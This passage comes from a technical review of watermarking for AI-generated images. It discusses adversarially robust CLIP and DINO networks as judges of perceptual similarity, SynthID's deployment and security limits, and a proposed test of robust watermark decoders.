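The second network isn't really a model of human vision. It may miss something that a person would notice. It can also penalize a statistical trace that nobody would see, which removes signal without making the picture look better. A more human-like network might therefore let the encoder hide a stronger mark.

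### Robust models as judges of similarity

Adversarial training may provide such a judge. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) used adversarial examples to further train CLIP and DINO, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers. One of their methods trains the network to produce nearly the same numbers for an attacked picture as the original network produces for the clean one.

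They then tested how well the networks predict human judgements of similarity. People had seen a reference picture and chosen which of two others looked more like it. The table shows how often each network made the same choice, with and without an attack of 4/255 on the reference picture.

| Network | Standard | Standard, attacked | Robust | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 71.8% |
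| CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 81.7% | 0.0% | 87.2% | 65.4% |
| DINO, ViT-B/16 | 90.2% | 1.1% | 90.9% | 72.2% |

Here, adversarial training improved both robustness and agreement with people, without reducing accuracy on unattacked images. Each robust network was trained from the standard network it was compared with, so differences in architecture can't explain the gains. But adversarial training could still have caused both improvements without either one causing the other.

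A robust visibility measure would be harder for an encoder to exploit. An encoder trained to keep the measure low is in effect attacking it, and may find a visible mark that still scores low. Adversarially training the measure should correct some of these errors.

But the same training makes the network less sensitive to faint changes, and a visible pattern in a clear sky may change the pixels by only a few steps. The pictures in the table test broad similarity, such as pose, colour and the number of objects. Another test, in which people compared small distorted patches, is closer to judging a watermark. The robust ViT-B/32 matched their choices 74.1% of the time, against 69.1% for the standard version, so it disagreed with people much more often than on the pictures in the table.

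An attacker could use the same similarity measure to keep an altered picture close to the original in ways that matter to people. These tests don't show whether attackers or owners would gain more. Croce and colleagues studied similarity, image search and content filtering, not watermarks.

A company that keeps a record of its generated pictures could use image search to recognise a copy by its content, even after someone has removed the watermark. In a related task, detecting unsafe pictures by comparing them with known ones, the robust CLIP kept 75% accuracy under an attack of size 8/255, while the other models fell below 40%. A search system would still have to avoid matching unrelated pictures that look similar.

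### SynthID in use

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's SynthID had marked more than ten billion images and video frames across Google's services. SynthID adds the mark after generation, so it works with any generator. Marks of this type were the most vulnerable to regeneration in the WARP benchmark, but WARP doesn't include SynthID.

Gowal and colleagues separate robustness to everyday changes from security against malicious use, such as removing or forging the watermark, copying the model and extracting its secrets. They say preventing removal and forgery generally requires an adversarially robust detector, but that this is only one part of security. A company can also limit how often outsiders query the detector, or give customers only the encoder. When the paper appeared, only trusted testers could use the verification service.

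These restrictions protect the mark by limiting what an attacker can learn, much as a secret key does, but they also make it harder for the public to check images. Gowal and colleagues expect that platforms will eventually run detectors on most of the content shared online, which would let many more people observe how the detectors respond.

Gowal and colleagues state that perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive. This agrees with the impossibility results, though those results concern idealised attackers and don't measure how difficult or expensive it would be to remove a SynthID mark. Gowal and colleagues report state-of-the-art quality and robustness to common changes for SynthID-O, a version available to partners. They compared it with other methods at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ten times the rate in WARP. A platform that screened 100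 million unmarked pictures at that rate would wrongly flag about 100,000.

There is little independent evidence of how well SynthID withstands attacks. *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of deepfake detection, reports that Han and colleagues weakened SynthID's signal with basic image alterations, and that another team removed similar systems' watermarks by regenerating the images. It gives no detection rates for either. A weakened signal may still be detectable, so the study's account doesn't show how often SynthID fails.

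### The missing test of robust decoders

None of these studies tests whether more watermarks survive when the decoder uses a robust or human-like network. The closest method in WARP is SSL, which hides its message in the features of a standard DINO network and benefits from that network's tolerance of ordinary edits. Abud and colleagues place SSL among the older methods, whose marks soon become visible as messages get longer. They didn't compare SSL with a version built on a robust DINO.

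Croce and colleagues' networks would make such a comparison possible. A researcher could build the same watermark on the standard and the robust DINO, with the same message length and false-positive rate, and adjust both marks until people found them equally hard to see. The researcher could then test which mark lasts longer under attacks adapted to each decoder. The attacks would have to include regeneration, because AdvMark's first stage helped little against it.

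The robust decoder might well do worse, because it is trained to ignore changes of up to four steps per value, and a mark like Pixel Seal's typically changes each value by about one. The encoder would probably need a stronger mark to get any message through, and people might see it. The robust decoder would be worth using only if the benefit of ignoring the attacker's changes outweighed the harm of ignoring the owner's.
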